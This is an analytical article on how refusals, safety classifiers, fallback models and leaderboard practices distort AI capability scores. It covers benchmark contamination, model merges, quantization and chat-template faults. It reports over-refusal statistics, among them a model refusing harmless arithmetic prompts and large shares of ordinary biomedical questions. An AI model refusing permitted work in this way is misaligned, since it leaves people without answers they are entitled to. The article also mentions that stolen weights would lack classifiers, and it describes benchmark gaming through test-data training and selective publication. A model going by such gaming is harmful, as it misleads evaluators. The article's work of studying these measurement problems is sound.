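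Anthropic published scores for both products on four tests:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, a harder version | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, work at a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

The classifiers lowered the score by at most half a point on three of the four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9 percent of the attempts triggered a refusal, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. The score fell by 3.7 points. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole test, so giving it a random fifth of the attempts should lower the score by only about 1.1 points.

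One possible explanation is that the blocked tasks were the ones on which Mythos 5 had its largest lead. This is plausible because the classifiers are meant to detect cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5 is especially strong at it. Another is that taking over a half-finished task is harder than starting it. The difference could also be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.3 points with 445 attempts for each model, assuming the attempts are independent.

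Anthropic gave no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. The classifiers block that kind of work, so nearly every point would have come from Opus 4.8. Leaving out the test is reasonable, but Fable 5's published scores therefore omit the area where users lose the most. Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 percent on ProgramBench.

### When a second model supplies the answers

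For a later version, a change of scoring rule cut one score by more than half. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests in September with two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, available to take over refused requests. Vals AI then scored the same results again, counting every task on which one of them had helped as a failure:

| Test | With fallback | Assisted tasks counted as failures |
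|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67 | 5.83 |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping computer services running. The fallback models helped on 195 of the 262 tasks in that test. The two percentages correspond to 60 and 28 completed tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore completed 28 of the 67 tasks it attempted alone (42 percent) and 32 of the 195 it attempted with help (16 percent).

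Fable 5.1 could thus have a score of 11, 23 or 42 percent on SRE Bench. The 11 percent score treats the three-quarters of tasks that the classifiers blocked as failures. The 23 percent score comes mostly from tasks on which another model did some or all of the work. The 42 percent score covers only the quarter of tasks that the classifiers let through, which may have been unusually easy. None of these scores is a good estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on the whole test if the classifiers blocked nothing.

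Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 completed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. On tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the success rate was 17.6 percent. Over all tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 percent.

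GPT-5.5 did about as well on the full set as on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder than the others, and the change of model is a more likely reason for the lower success rate. The article also gives a refusal rate of about 35 percent, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If 35 percent of the tasks had a success rate of 17.6 and the rest 22.8, the overall score would be 21.0. A score of 22.0 implies that only about 15 percent were diverted. The 35 percent may include tasks on which the classifiers intervened without changing which model did most of the task, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

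Leaving out refused tasks can also change which of two models ranks higher. Tessl, a company that sells tools for software agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl excluded another 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those as zero lowers Fable 5's average to about 90.3, which puts it behind Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 did roughly as well on the 26 as on the rest. Tessl disclosed the exclusion, so readers can recalculate the scores with refusals counted as zero.

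A product's scores can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and later restored it. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the restored version scored 54.8 percent on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering test, about 10 points below the June version. Almost all of the loss was on tasks that require diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33. The score on tasks that require connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional services work, the restored version completed 243 of 480 tasks and the earlier one completed 246.

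Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that sends more harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The pattern fits this explanation, because a general loss of ability should have lowered the other scores too. But Mercor doesn't report how many requests the classifier diverted, so its explanation is only a reasonable inference.

### Refusals that come from the weights

Fable 5's classifiers sit outside the model, so its results isolate the effect of refusals on scores but can't show what a value change does to the weights. A filter doesn't change the answers it lets through. Training a model to refuse can also change the answers it still gives, for example by making it more hesitant, adding warnings or damaging its knowledge. PSYCHOSAFE, which tried to teach more supportive refusals, lowered a model's MMLU score by 4 points. Refusals probably don't explain that drop, because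 the test probably used likelihood scoring, which they don't affect.

Refusals that come from training are also harder to count. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it returns a machine-readable label and usually the policy area that triggered the block. A retrained model returns only text, so an evaluator has to decide whether a response that gives general safety advice and half an answer is a refusal. Two evaluators who agree on the scoring rule can get different scores because they disagree about what counts as a refusal. The model may also refuse one wording of a question and answer another.

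The model underlying Fable 5 can decline a request on its own, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that these refusals return the same signal as the classifiers' blocks. Evaluators have to check the category to tell them apart. This distinction is essential for a study of value changes because only the model's own refusals could come from its training.

Some refusals are unrelated to a question's subject. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a category for requests that a model reproduce its internal reasoning in its response, for instance by filling in a scratchpad before answering. Many benchmark prompts ask for something similar, because written working tends to improve answers to mathematics problems. An evaluator who uses an old prompt of this kind on a newer model could get refusals on harmless arithmetic. Anthropic recommends no fallback for that category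 and advises changing the prompt.

After a fallback moves a conversation to a second model, later turns may go straight to that model for about an hour. No model refuses on those turns, so an evaluator who counts only refusals will underestimate how many turns the second model answered. If the second model is overloaded, the evaluator gets the refusal back instead of an answer, so the same test could produce a lower score at a busy time of day.

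### Scoring the model or the product

The case for scoring the product with its filters and fallbacks in place is that people use it that way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score taken without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. A biologist choosing between subscriptions doesn't benefit from knowledge that a filter blocks. Answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, also help users, so a rule that counts them as failures makes the service look worse than it is for anyone who has the fallback turned on.

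Tests of dangerous abilities also need to score the product with its safeguards. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks in a mode that blocked requests instead of passing them on, and Fable 5 made no progress on any task. This score of zero is evidence that the safeguards work, but not that the model lacks the skill.

The same example also gives a reason to score the model without its classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that a well-resourced state might be able to steal the weights, and the thief would then have the model without the classifiers. Estimating that risk requires measuring the ability of Mythos 5, not Fable 5. Scores for the model alone are also easier to compare over time, because a company can adjust its filters at any moment. The fallback makes companies harder to compare too, since one company's score may include a second model's work and another's may not.

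Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. Measuring how a value change affected a model's abilities requires a score for the model. With a fallback, a model that had become unable or unwilling to do any chemistry could keep nearly all of its score, as Fable 5 did on GPQA Diamond. With refusals counted as failures, a model could appear to have lost about 40 percent of its scientific knowledge, as Fable 5 would on that test, even if it had lost none. Someone deciding whether the changed model is still useful needs a score for the product, and should weigh each refusal by how much worse off it leaves the person who asked.

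Evaluators have no common policy on refusals and fallbacks. Vals AI's main scores for both Fable models include the fallback, but it has also published the stricter figures. Its *Methodology* distinguishes between testing models, agents and finished products but has no rule on refusals or fallbacks for any of them. *Agents' Last Exam* reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and for the full set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a different reason, because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

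Artificial Analysis says in the current rules for its index that questions blocked by every available service may lower a model's score, but it calls the effect not material. That may be true of most models. About 8 percent of Fable 5's tasks were blocked on the June version of the index, so for a model like this the effect could be immaterial only if a fallback answers most of the blocked tasks.

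A testing program's default setting may influence how refusals are scored more than any written policy does. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a widely available program for running benchmarks. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect by default treats a refusal as just another response, which typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Evaluators can instead have Inspect report each refusal as an error, or send refused requests to a second model and record which model produced each response. If they change neither setting, a before-and-after comparison will count every new refusal as lost capability.

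No single rule suits every purpose, and evaluators don't have to pick one. If they published the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for both models, readers could work out every score in the 100-question table except those that involve a fallback. For those, readers would also need to know how many of the refused questions the second model got right. Vals AI's September report gives nearly this much detail for SRE Bench, so readers can calculate that Fable 5.1 completed 28 tasks by itself.

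## Why leaderboard scores of community fine-tunes mislead

People choosing a community fine-tune often have only the score its maker reports and a score for the original model that someone else measured. Someone who tests both models can at least use the same settings and decide how to count refusals.

Many publicly available models with changed values are community fine-tunes, and their makers can cite a leaderboard score close to the original's as proof that the model lost no capability. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate documentation*, the scores on a model's page often come from its author. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, who ran the company's leaderboard for open-weight models, listed "earning public recognition" among the reasons people used it to test their fine-tuned models.

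### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a team at the company had tried to compare several published models and found it nearly impossible, because developers gave no code for reproducing their scores and mostly used the prompts that suited their own models best. The leaderboard team gave every model the same questions in the same order, at first from four tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and the science exam ARC.

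Users then noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed an error in how the testing program cut text into tokens, and expected a newer version to add about 5 points to LLaMA-based models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes a wider check, in which the company ran the same MMLU questions through three different programs. Their prompts differed by only a few words, such as an extra line reading "Choices:", but they marked the answers differently:

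- The original program, from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, compares the probabilities of the four letters.
- Stanford's HELM requires the model to write the right letter.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used, at that time compared the total log-probabilities of the four full answers, each with its letter and text.

| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
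| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

If someone had retrained LLaMA 65B without harming its capability, then compared the original's score in Meta's paper with the new model's score on the leaderboard, the retraining would have seemed to have reduced its capability by about 15 points. The choice of program also changed the ranking, since Falcon 40B came first under the Harness and third under the other two programs.

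Running both models through the same program removes that error, but the program may still understate the difference between them. LLaMA 65B beat LLaMA 7B by 28.5 points under the original program but by only 14.6 under the Harness. If changing the large model's values had reduced it to the small model's level, the loss measured under the Harness would have been about half that measured under the original program.

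A volunteer rewrote the Harness's version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face began retesting the models. Scores published elsewhere remained hard to compare. Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that developers were still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts.

The next dispute was over DROP, the test of reading and arithmetic on which InstructGPT had lost so many points. Hugging Face added it in late 2023 with two other tests, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* traces the low scores to the marking program, which cut off each response at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12 and was marked wrong. Many good models wrote the right number, then started a new line and invented another passage, copying the layout of the examples in the prompt. The program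 couldn't recognise a number followed by a line break, and it also counted the invented words against the model.

DROP's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how much of the response is in the reference answer, and how much of the reference answer is in the response. In Hugging Face's example the reference is "10", and the response has "10" plus six other distinct words:

F1 = 2 × (1/7) × 1 / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

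So this correct answer, which earned zero, would have earned only 25 out of 100 even if the program had recognised the number. A value change that taught a model to stop after its answer could have greatly raised its DROP score without improving its reading comprehension.

Hugging Face removed DROP from its leaderboard rather than correct the scores. Correcting them would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update that added DROP and two other tests had already taken eight years of GPU time. That December, *Remove DROP* (mrfakename, 2023) took the test out of a community tool for copying leaderboard results onto models' pages.

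GSM8K had a similar fault. The program ended a response at the first colon, so a model that began with "Let's work through this step by step:" could be cut off and marked wrong before it did any arithmetic. Some models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K and later did reasonably well on a harder mathematics test. Preference training often makes models wordier, and that alone could lower their GSM8K scores on this leaderboard even if their mathematical ability hadn't changed.

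### Flags, merges and a second version

As more people competed for the top places, Hugging Face found signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, because some popular fine-tuning datasets included those benchmarks. Hugging Face's *FAQ* describes how users could flag a model that was trained on the test data or copied from another model without credit. The model's maker could then dispute the flag in a public discussion.

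Model merging made contamination harder to trace. Merging combines the weights of several existing models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training. If one of those models has memorised test answers, the merged model can inherit some of them, and its maker may not know. Some top-ranked models came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. Hugging Face warned that merged models can score higher on tests without always performing better in real use.

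The leaderboard hid merges by default, along with flagged and deleted models. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369, who made merges, objected that this made honest work look suspect. Other makers left the merge label off their models. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, the user fblgit asked Hugging Face to either enforce the label or drop it, and a member of the leaderboard team offered to flag any cases users reported.

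In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests on its leaderboard. The new ones were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, the hardest problems from the MATH mathematics test, the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, and MuSR, which includes murder mysteries about 1,000 words long. GPQA's questions are available only on request, to reduce the risk of contamination. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places. Gaming of the old tests probably explains part of this movement, but the new tests also measure other abilities.

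Hugging Face also began to adjust scores for guessing:

normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Normalising scores so that random guessing earns zero makes differences on multiple-choice tests look larger. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a normalised score of 4.92 on GPQA, while the base model had 19.67. Guessing earns 25 percent on GPQA, so the raw scores were about 28.7 and 39.8 percent, a gap of 11 points instead of 15. Hugging Face wondered whether Meta's extensive fine-tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. It may have, and the leaderboard was useful for showing the drop. But the leaderboard also let people choose whether to test a model with its chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's, and a poor choice could lower a chat model's score.

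### Retirement and replacement

In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several community-maintained alternatives. One user complained in reply that hobbyists no longer had anywhere to compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

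Hugging Face introduced a decentralised replacement, Community Evals, in February 2026. A benchmark's maintainers can register it on the site, and its page then collects scores from individual models' pages. The maintainers publish a file that specifies how to run the test, and the site keeps a history of every submission (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). Anyone can propose a score, and a badge marks scores that others can reproduce (Hugging Face, *Community Evals*, 2026).

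These rules make it harder to invent a score or to test a model with unusual settings. They do much less about contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce its score. The history also omits variants that their makers tested privately and never submitted.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of institutions, began a separate project called Every Eval Ever the same month. The coalition wants evaluators to report results more consistently, since scores are now scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files. A shared format could make it easier to notice that two MMLU scores came from different evaluation programs.

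### How a score can hide a loss

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, and a value change costs it 3 points of real ability. The fine-tuning data also happens to contain 93 of the questions with their answers. The changed model would have got about 53 of those right anyway, so memorising all 93 gains it 40 marks, or 4 points:

measured change = −3 + 4 = +1

The maker of a fine-tune can truthfully report that its score rose by a point, even though the model is worse than before on any question that wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

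A fine-tune's maker can train it on test questions without intending to. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* notes that a model can cheat on many evaluations "accidentally or not". A common precaution is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. For example, a training question about how many tickets are in a roll numbered from 25 to 100 gives away the answer to MMLU's question about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, though the two questions share almost no words.

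A model can also gain points by practising the type of task, without seeing any test questions. GSM8K comes with thousands of training problems for this purpose. A maker who adds them to conversations about, say, political neutrality will probably make the model better at GSM8K-style school mathematics. Some of that improvement is real, but it comes from the practice rather than the new values, and it can easily hide a loss in reasoning caused by the value change.

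The obvious control is to give both models the same practice before comparing them. In the example above, suppose the 4 points had come from practice instead of leaked questions. If the same practice lifts the original from 60 to 64, and the changed model stays at 61 because it has nothing left to gain, the 3-point loss reappears. Real results won't be this neat. Extra training might restore some of the lost ability or weaken the new values, so the evaluator would no longer be testing quite the model that people download. The training also takes computing power that many hobbyists don't have. And practice can't correct for memorised test questions, so the evaluator would need new ones.

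### Publishing only the best variant

Even tests run honestly on clean data can mislead if the maker trains many variants and publishes the one with the highest score. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the mean, which is enough to hide a true loss of 3 points.

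The spread can be much larger. In Yuan's eight runs of the same preference training, the score for sorting queries fell by about 30 points on average but by only 17 in the best run. Some of that run's advantage may have been real, but publishing it alone would have made the recipe look far safer than it was.

The best-documented dispute about selective publication concerns large companies. Chatbot Arena, which burtenshaw recommended as the first place to look for the best model, shows people two anonymous responses and ranks models by their votes. Researchers at the AI company Cohere and elsewhere analysed 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that some companies gained an unfair advantage by testing variants in private and by having their models appear in more contests, which gave them more data on what voters like.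 Cohere also sells models, so it has an interest in the outcome. LMArena, the company behind the Arena, defended the platform's integrity in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said that critiques must rest on accurate data and a correct understanding of its policies.

Meta entered the Arena leaderboard with a version of Llama-4-Maverick that it had customised to please human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and that the Arena would add the version published on Hugging Face and tighten its policies. Hobbyists can only retrain the published weights, so if the original model's score belongs to an unreleased version, a community fine-tune will appear to have lost ability that its starting point never had.

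### Mismatched quantizers and outdated templates

Community fine-tunes also have unintended technical differences, like the serving fault that garbled R1 1776. Two such differences arose in Fafuła's study of weekly share-price predictions, which found that removing refusals made two models more optimistic.

In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original and a modified model that had been compressed to 4 bits with different compression programs (quantizers). The modified model hardly ever gave low confidence ratings, which seemed to show that removing refusals had also removed its doubt. When Fafuła repeated the comparison with the 16-bit weights as published, the modified Gemma gave more low ratings than the original, so the pilot's result had mostly reflected differences between the quantizers. When asked the same question five times, the pilot's models also contradicted themselves in 45 percent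 of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the 16-bit models. Fafuła attributes this partly to the heavy compression and partly to a more complicated prompt.

The other fault was in the modified Gemma's chat template, which was older than the original's and mishandled the format in which Fafuła's program sent messages. The system prompt, the opening instructions to act as a research director, reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks, with codes in place of line breaks. The model could still interpret the prompt and gave valid answers, so its output didn't reveal the problem.

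Fafuła caught the template mismatch by putting the same messages through both templates, converting the text to tokens and comparing the two sequences, then checking their lengths against the token counts the server had logged for each request. The two Qwen models matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week, but the Gemma models didn't because the stray punctuation added tokens. Fafuła discarded the modified Gemma's entire run and repeated it with the original model's template.

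The rise in optimism about large companies was bigger in the repeated run, so the faulty template had made a real effect look smaller than it was. The quantizers had produced a false effect. Because technical faults can distort results in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for them by assuming that fine-tunes always look worse, or always look better, than they are.

The Open LLM Leaderboard let submitters choose a model's precision and whether to use its chat template, so it might list a 16-bit original tested with its template next to a 4-bit fine-tune tested without one. Readers could display each entry's precision, but they had to know that it mattered. Before June 2024, the leaderboard couldn't apply chat templates, which may have disadvantaged models with heavy conversational training.

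### The UGI Leaderboard

The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard focuses on the models for which this matters most. It tests a model's knowledge of subjects that models commonly refuse to discuss, and whether the model will provide that knowledge. Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd runs the leaderboard and was still adding community-modified models in 2026.

DontPlanToEnd keeps the questions private so nobody can train on them, but people can still select models by their published scores. DontPlanToEnd reports an experiment in which someone combined the 8-billion-weight models that did best in each of the leaderboard's categories. If those models did best partly by luck, their combination may look better on this leaderboard than elsewhere. Private questions also make errors harder to find. Outsiders helped discover the faults in DROP because they could read the questions, the responses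 and the marking code.

*Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* is a discussion between DontPlanToEnd and the leaderboard's users about its weaknesses. The leaderboard then compressed all models to about 4 bits per weight, the format many hobbyists use. This treated an original and its fine-tune alike, although DontPlanToEnd planned to compress models less to show them at their best. One user cited MMLU scores of 65.23 at 8 bits, 64.64 at 4 bits and 62.89 at 3 bits for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. An evaluator who compared an 8-bit original with a 3-bit fine-tune would therefore find a loss of over 2 points even if the value change had not affected capability.

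The leaderboard published separate scores for willingness and intelligence, but neither was very reliable. A user worked out that the willingness score rested on only 11 questions, so a single answer separated a 9.1 from a perfect 10. If the questions are independent, a model that complies with 90 percent of such requests would get a perfect score about 31 percent of the time (0.9¹¹).

The intelligence score had a deeper problem, because it came from questions that a model might also refuse. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a thread Animus777 started, a user asked whether a high rank meant that a model was smarter or just less censored. DontPlanToEnd replied that raw intelligence was hard to measure with a test made up almost entirely of questions about censored topics. The score used the questions on which larger models did best. As another user objected, choosing questions this way assumes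 that larger models are smarter, and could underrate a small model that reasons well.

DontPlanToEnd planned to replace it with a separate set of ordinary questions that no model would have a reason to refuse. That would allow a much cleaner comparison between an original model and a version with its refusals removed. But the questions wouldn't test what the models know about sensitive subjects, where a value change might do the most damage and the original's refusals make its knowledge hardest to measure.

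## Separating willingness to answer from ability to answer

The UGI Leaderboard's intelligence score was hard to interpret because a model could lose a point either by refusing a question or by not knowing the answer. Any test on which models refuse some questions has this problem.

Let *w*ᵢ be the chance that a model attempts question *i*, and *a*ᵢ the chance that it gets the question right when it does its best. Over *n* questions, its expected score is:

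share correct = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of *w*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ

A score of 54 percent could come from a model that attempts everything and has a 54 percent chance on each question. It could also come from one that attempts 60 percent of the questions and has a 90 percent chance on each. If willingness had nothing to do with ability, the evaluator could count the refusals and divide the share correct by the share attempted. But refusals tend to cluster in certain topics, and models are better at some topics than others, so *w* and *a* vary together:

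share correct = average *w* × average *a* + covariance of *w* and *a*

The covariance is positive if the model tends to attempt the questions it is good at, and negative if it tends to refuse them. The evaluator can't calculate the covariance without knowing *a* for the questions the model refused.

The formula counts every attempt as the model's best effort. If a model knows the answer but tells the user something more agreeable, as can happen on TruthfulQA, it will look less able than it is.

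### Accuracy on answered questions

Answered-only accuracy is the share correct divided by the share attempted, which works out as:

answered-only accuracy = average *a* + (covariance of *w* and *a*) / average *w*

Suppose a test has 50 chemistry questions, of which a model can answer 90 percent, and 50 history questions, of which it can answer 50 percent. Its average ability is 70 percent. Here is what happens if it refuses 40 questions, all in one subject:

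| Refusals | Chemistry answered | History answered | Right answers | Answered-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 in chemistry | 10 | 50 | 34 | 57 |
| 40 in history | 50 | 10 | 50 | 83 |

The model's ability is the same in all three rows, but a developer who compared the answered-only figures before and after a value change could report a 13-point loss or a 13-point gain, depending on which subject the model had learned to avoid.

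In this example, the evaluator can fix the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each subject and averaging the two results. This works only if the model answers some questions in every subject and the questions it refuses within a subject are no harder or easier than the ones it answers.

Neither condition held when LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day in September 2026. The company ran 10,552 attempts at tasks in areas such as genomics, drug development and biosecurity. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks. Even if those 7 had been a random sample, a score of about 50 percent on them would have a standard error of 19 points.

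The tasks Fable 5.1 answered were unlikely to be a random sample, since its refusals across the company's benchmarks depended heavily on topic. It almost always refused tasks about how pathogens evade immunity or resist drugs, and often refused to interpret variants in the human genome. It never refused tasks on zebrafish, mice and other laboratory organisms, and seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. It also refused all the long tasks, so averaging by topic couldn't have revealed its ability on those.

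Refusals also depended on the harness, the program that gives a model its task and runs its commands. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in the Pi harness but 16.8 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same weights and tasks. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, refusing more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator who compared the two models in only one harness could therefore badly misjudge how much their willingness to answer differed. Scores that count only answered tasks would also cover different sets of tasks in the two harnesses.

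Answered-only scores can look more convincing when a model answers hundreds of questions. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate environments in text, recorded large numbers of refusals from four Claude models and didn't let a second model answer in their place. The last column multiplies the answered-only score by the share of items not refused.

| Model | Refused | Answered-only accuracy | Share correct |
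|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2 | 36.8 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9 | 36.6 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0 | 44.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 26.3 |

Fable 5.1 got three times as many items right as Fable 5, yet the two have almost the same answered-only accuracy. The newer model may therefore be more willing to answer but no more able. However, Fable 5 answered about 320 items and Fable 5.1 about 960, so at least two-thirds of the items in the newer model's average are missing from the older one's. If those items were harder, equal averages would mean that Fable 5.1 had improved. Fable 5's refusal rate also varied with the type of item, from 68.1 to 84.5 percent, while Fable 5.1's stayed at 40.9 percent. Comparing the models on only the items that both answered would be fairer, but it would not measure their ability on the rest.

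A model that is more willing to answer can also appear to know more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 got 67.2 percent of its AA-Omniscience questions right, the highest accuracy it had measured, against 65.4 percent for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also gave wrong answers to 72.6 percent of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6 percent for Fable 5. Its wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 percent of the test, the same 1.8-point increase as its right answers. A model with Fable 5's knowledge could have produced this result by guessing on a few more questions and getting half of them right.

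### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess about the refused questions can still put limits on a model's ability. At worst the model would have got all of them wrong, and at best all of them right:

share correct ≤ true accuracy ≤ share correct + share refused

The gap between the limits is the share refused, and a longer test doesn't narrow it. Sampling error comes on top.

The limits on a model's true accuracy are useful when it refuses few tasks. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and Fable 5.1 completed 79.0 percent of all tasks without help. If the assisted tasks are counted as refusals, its true accuracy is between 79.0 and 87.6 percent. On SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with three-quarters of the tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 10.7 to 85.1 percent, which is too wide to be of much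 use.

In the earlier 100-question example, a model gave 60 right answers before a value change and 54 after it, with 20 refusals. The limits put the changed model's true accuracy between 54% and 74%, so the change's effect on capability is between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 14. Apart from sampling error, the measured drop of 6 points may therefore overstate the loss of capability but can't understate it.

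When a value change removes refusals, the true loss of ability is at least as large as the measured drop. If the refusing model in the example is the original, the developer will report a gain of 6 points after the change. But the original might have scored as high as 74 if it had answered every question, so the change may have lowered ability by up to 14 points. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model with its refusals removed has kept its abilities, unless the original refused very few of the test questions.

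Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, provide the counts needed to work out such limits. They ran Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight medical benchmarks, with no fallback, and recorded refusals separately. Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On three of the text benchmarks the other models refused almost nothing:

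| Test | Fable 5, share correct | Limits on true accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Best score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 79.7 | 79.7 to 97.2 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA, questions on research abstracts | 65.0 | 65.0 to 85.0 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 57.7 | 57.7 to 70.1 | 66.1 | 54.6 |

Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched or beat every other model once they excluded refusals. But they compare its accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all the questions, which isn't a like-for-like comparison. On MedXpertQA, Fable 5 would still be ahead if it had got every refused question wrong. On PubMedQA, its accuracy on all the questions could be anywhere from well below the weakest of the other models to well above the strongest, depending on how many of the refused questions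 it would have got right.

For MedQA, the other models' answers help narrow the range. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering wrongly. All three other models got 215 of the 258 right. At most 36 of those 215 can be Fable 5's wrong answers, so it must have refused at least 179 questions that every other model answered correctly. If Fable 5 could have answered those too, its true accuracy is at least 93.8 percent. This fairly mild assumption shrinks the range from 17 points to about 3, but it still doesn't show which model is best, because the others scored between 94.3 and 96.0 percent.

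On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 got 55.56 percent of the questions right without its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and refused between 37.6 and 44.4 percent. Had it answered every question, it could have scored as high as 100 percent. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Opus 4.8's own score on the full test as 92.42 percent. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions passed to it, Fable 5 refused about 40.7 percent of the test and would have scored between 55.6 and 96.3 percent by answering everything.

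Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, scored 94.1, which narrows the range much further. If Fable 5 had scored the same without its classifiers, it would have correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions it refused, compared with about 94 percent of those it did answer. The 95 percent figure depends on the estimated number of refusals and could be anywhere from 87 to 100 percent. Even at the low end, the classifiers seem to have blocked mostly questions that the model could answer.

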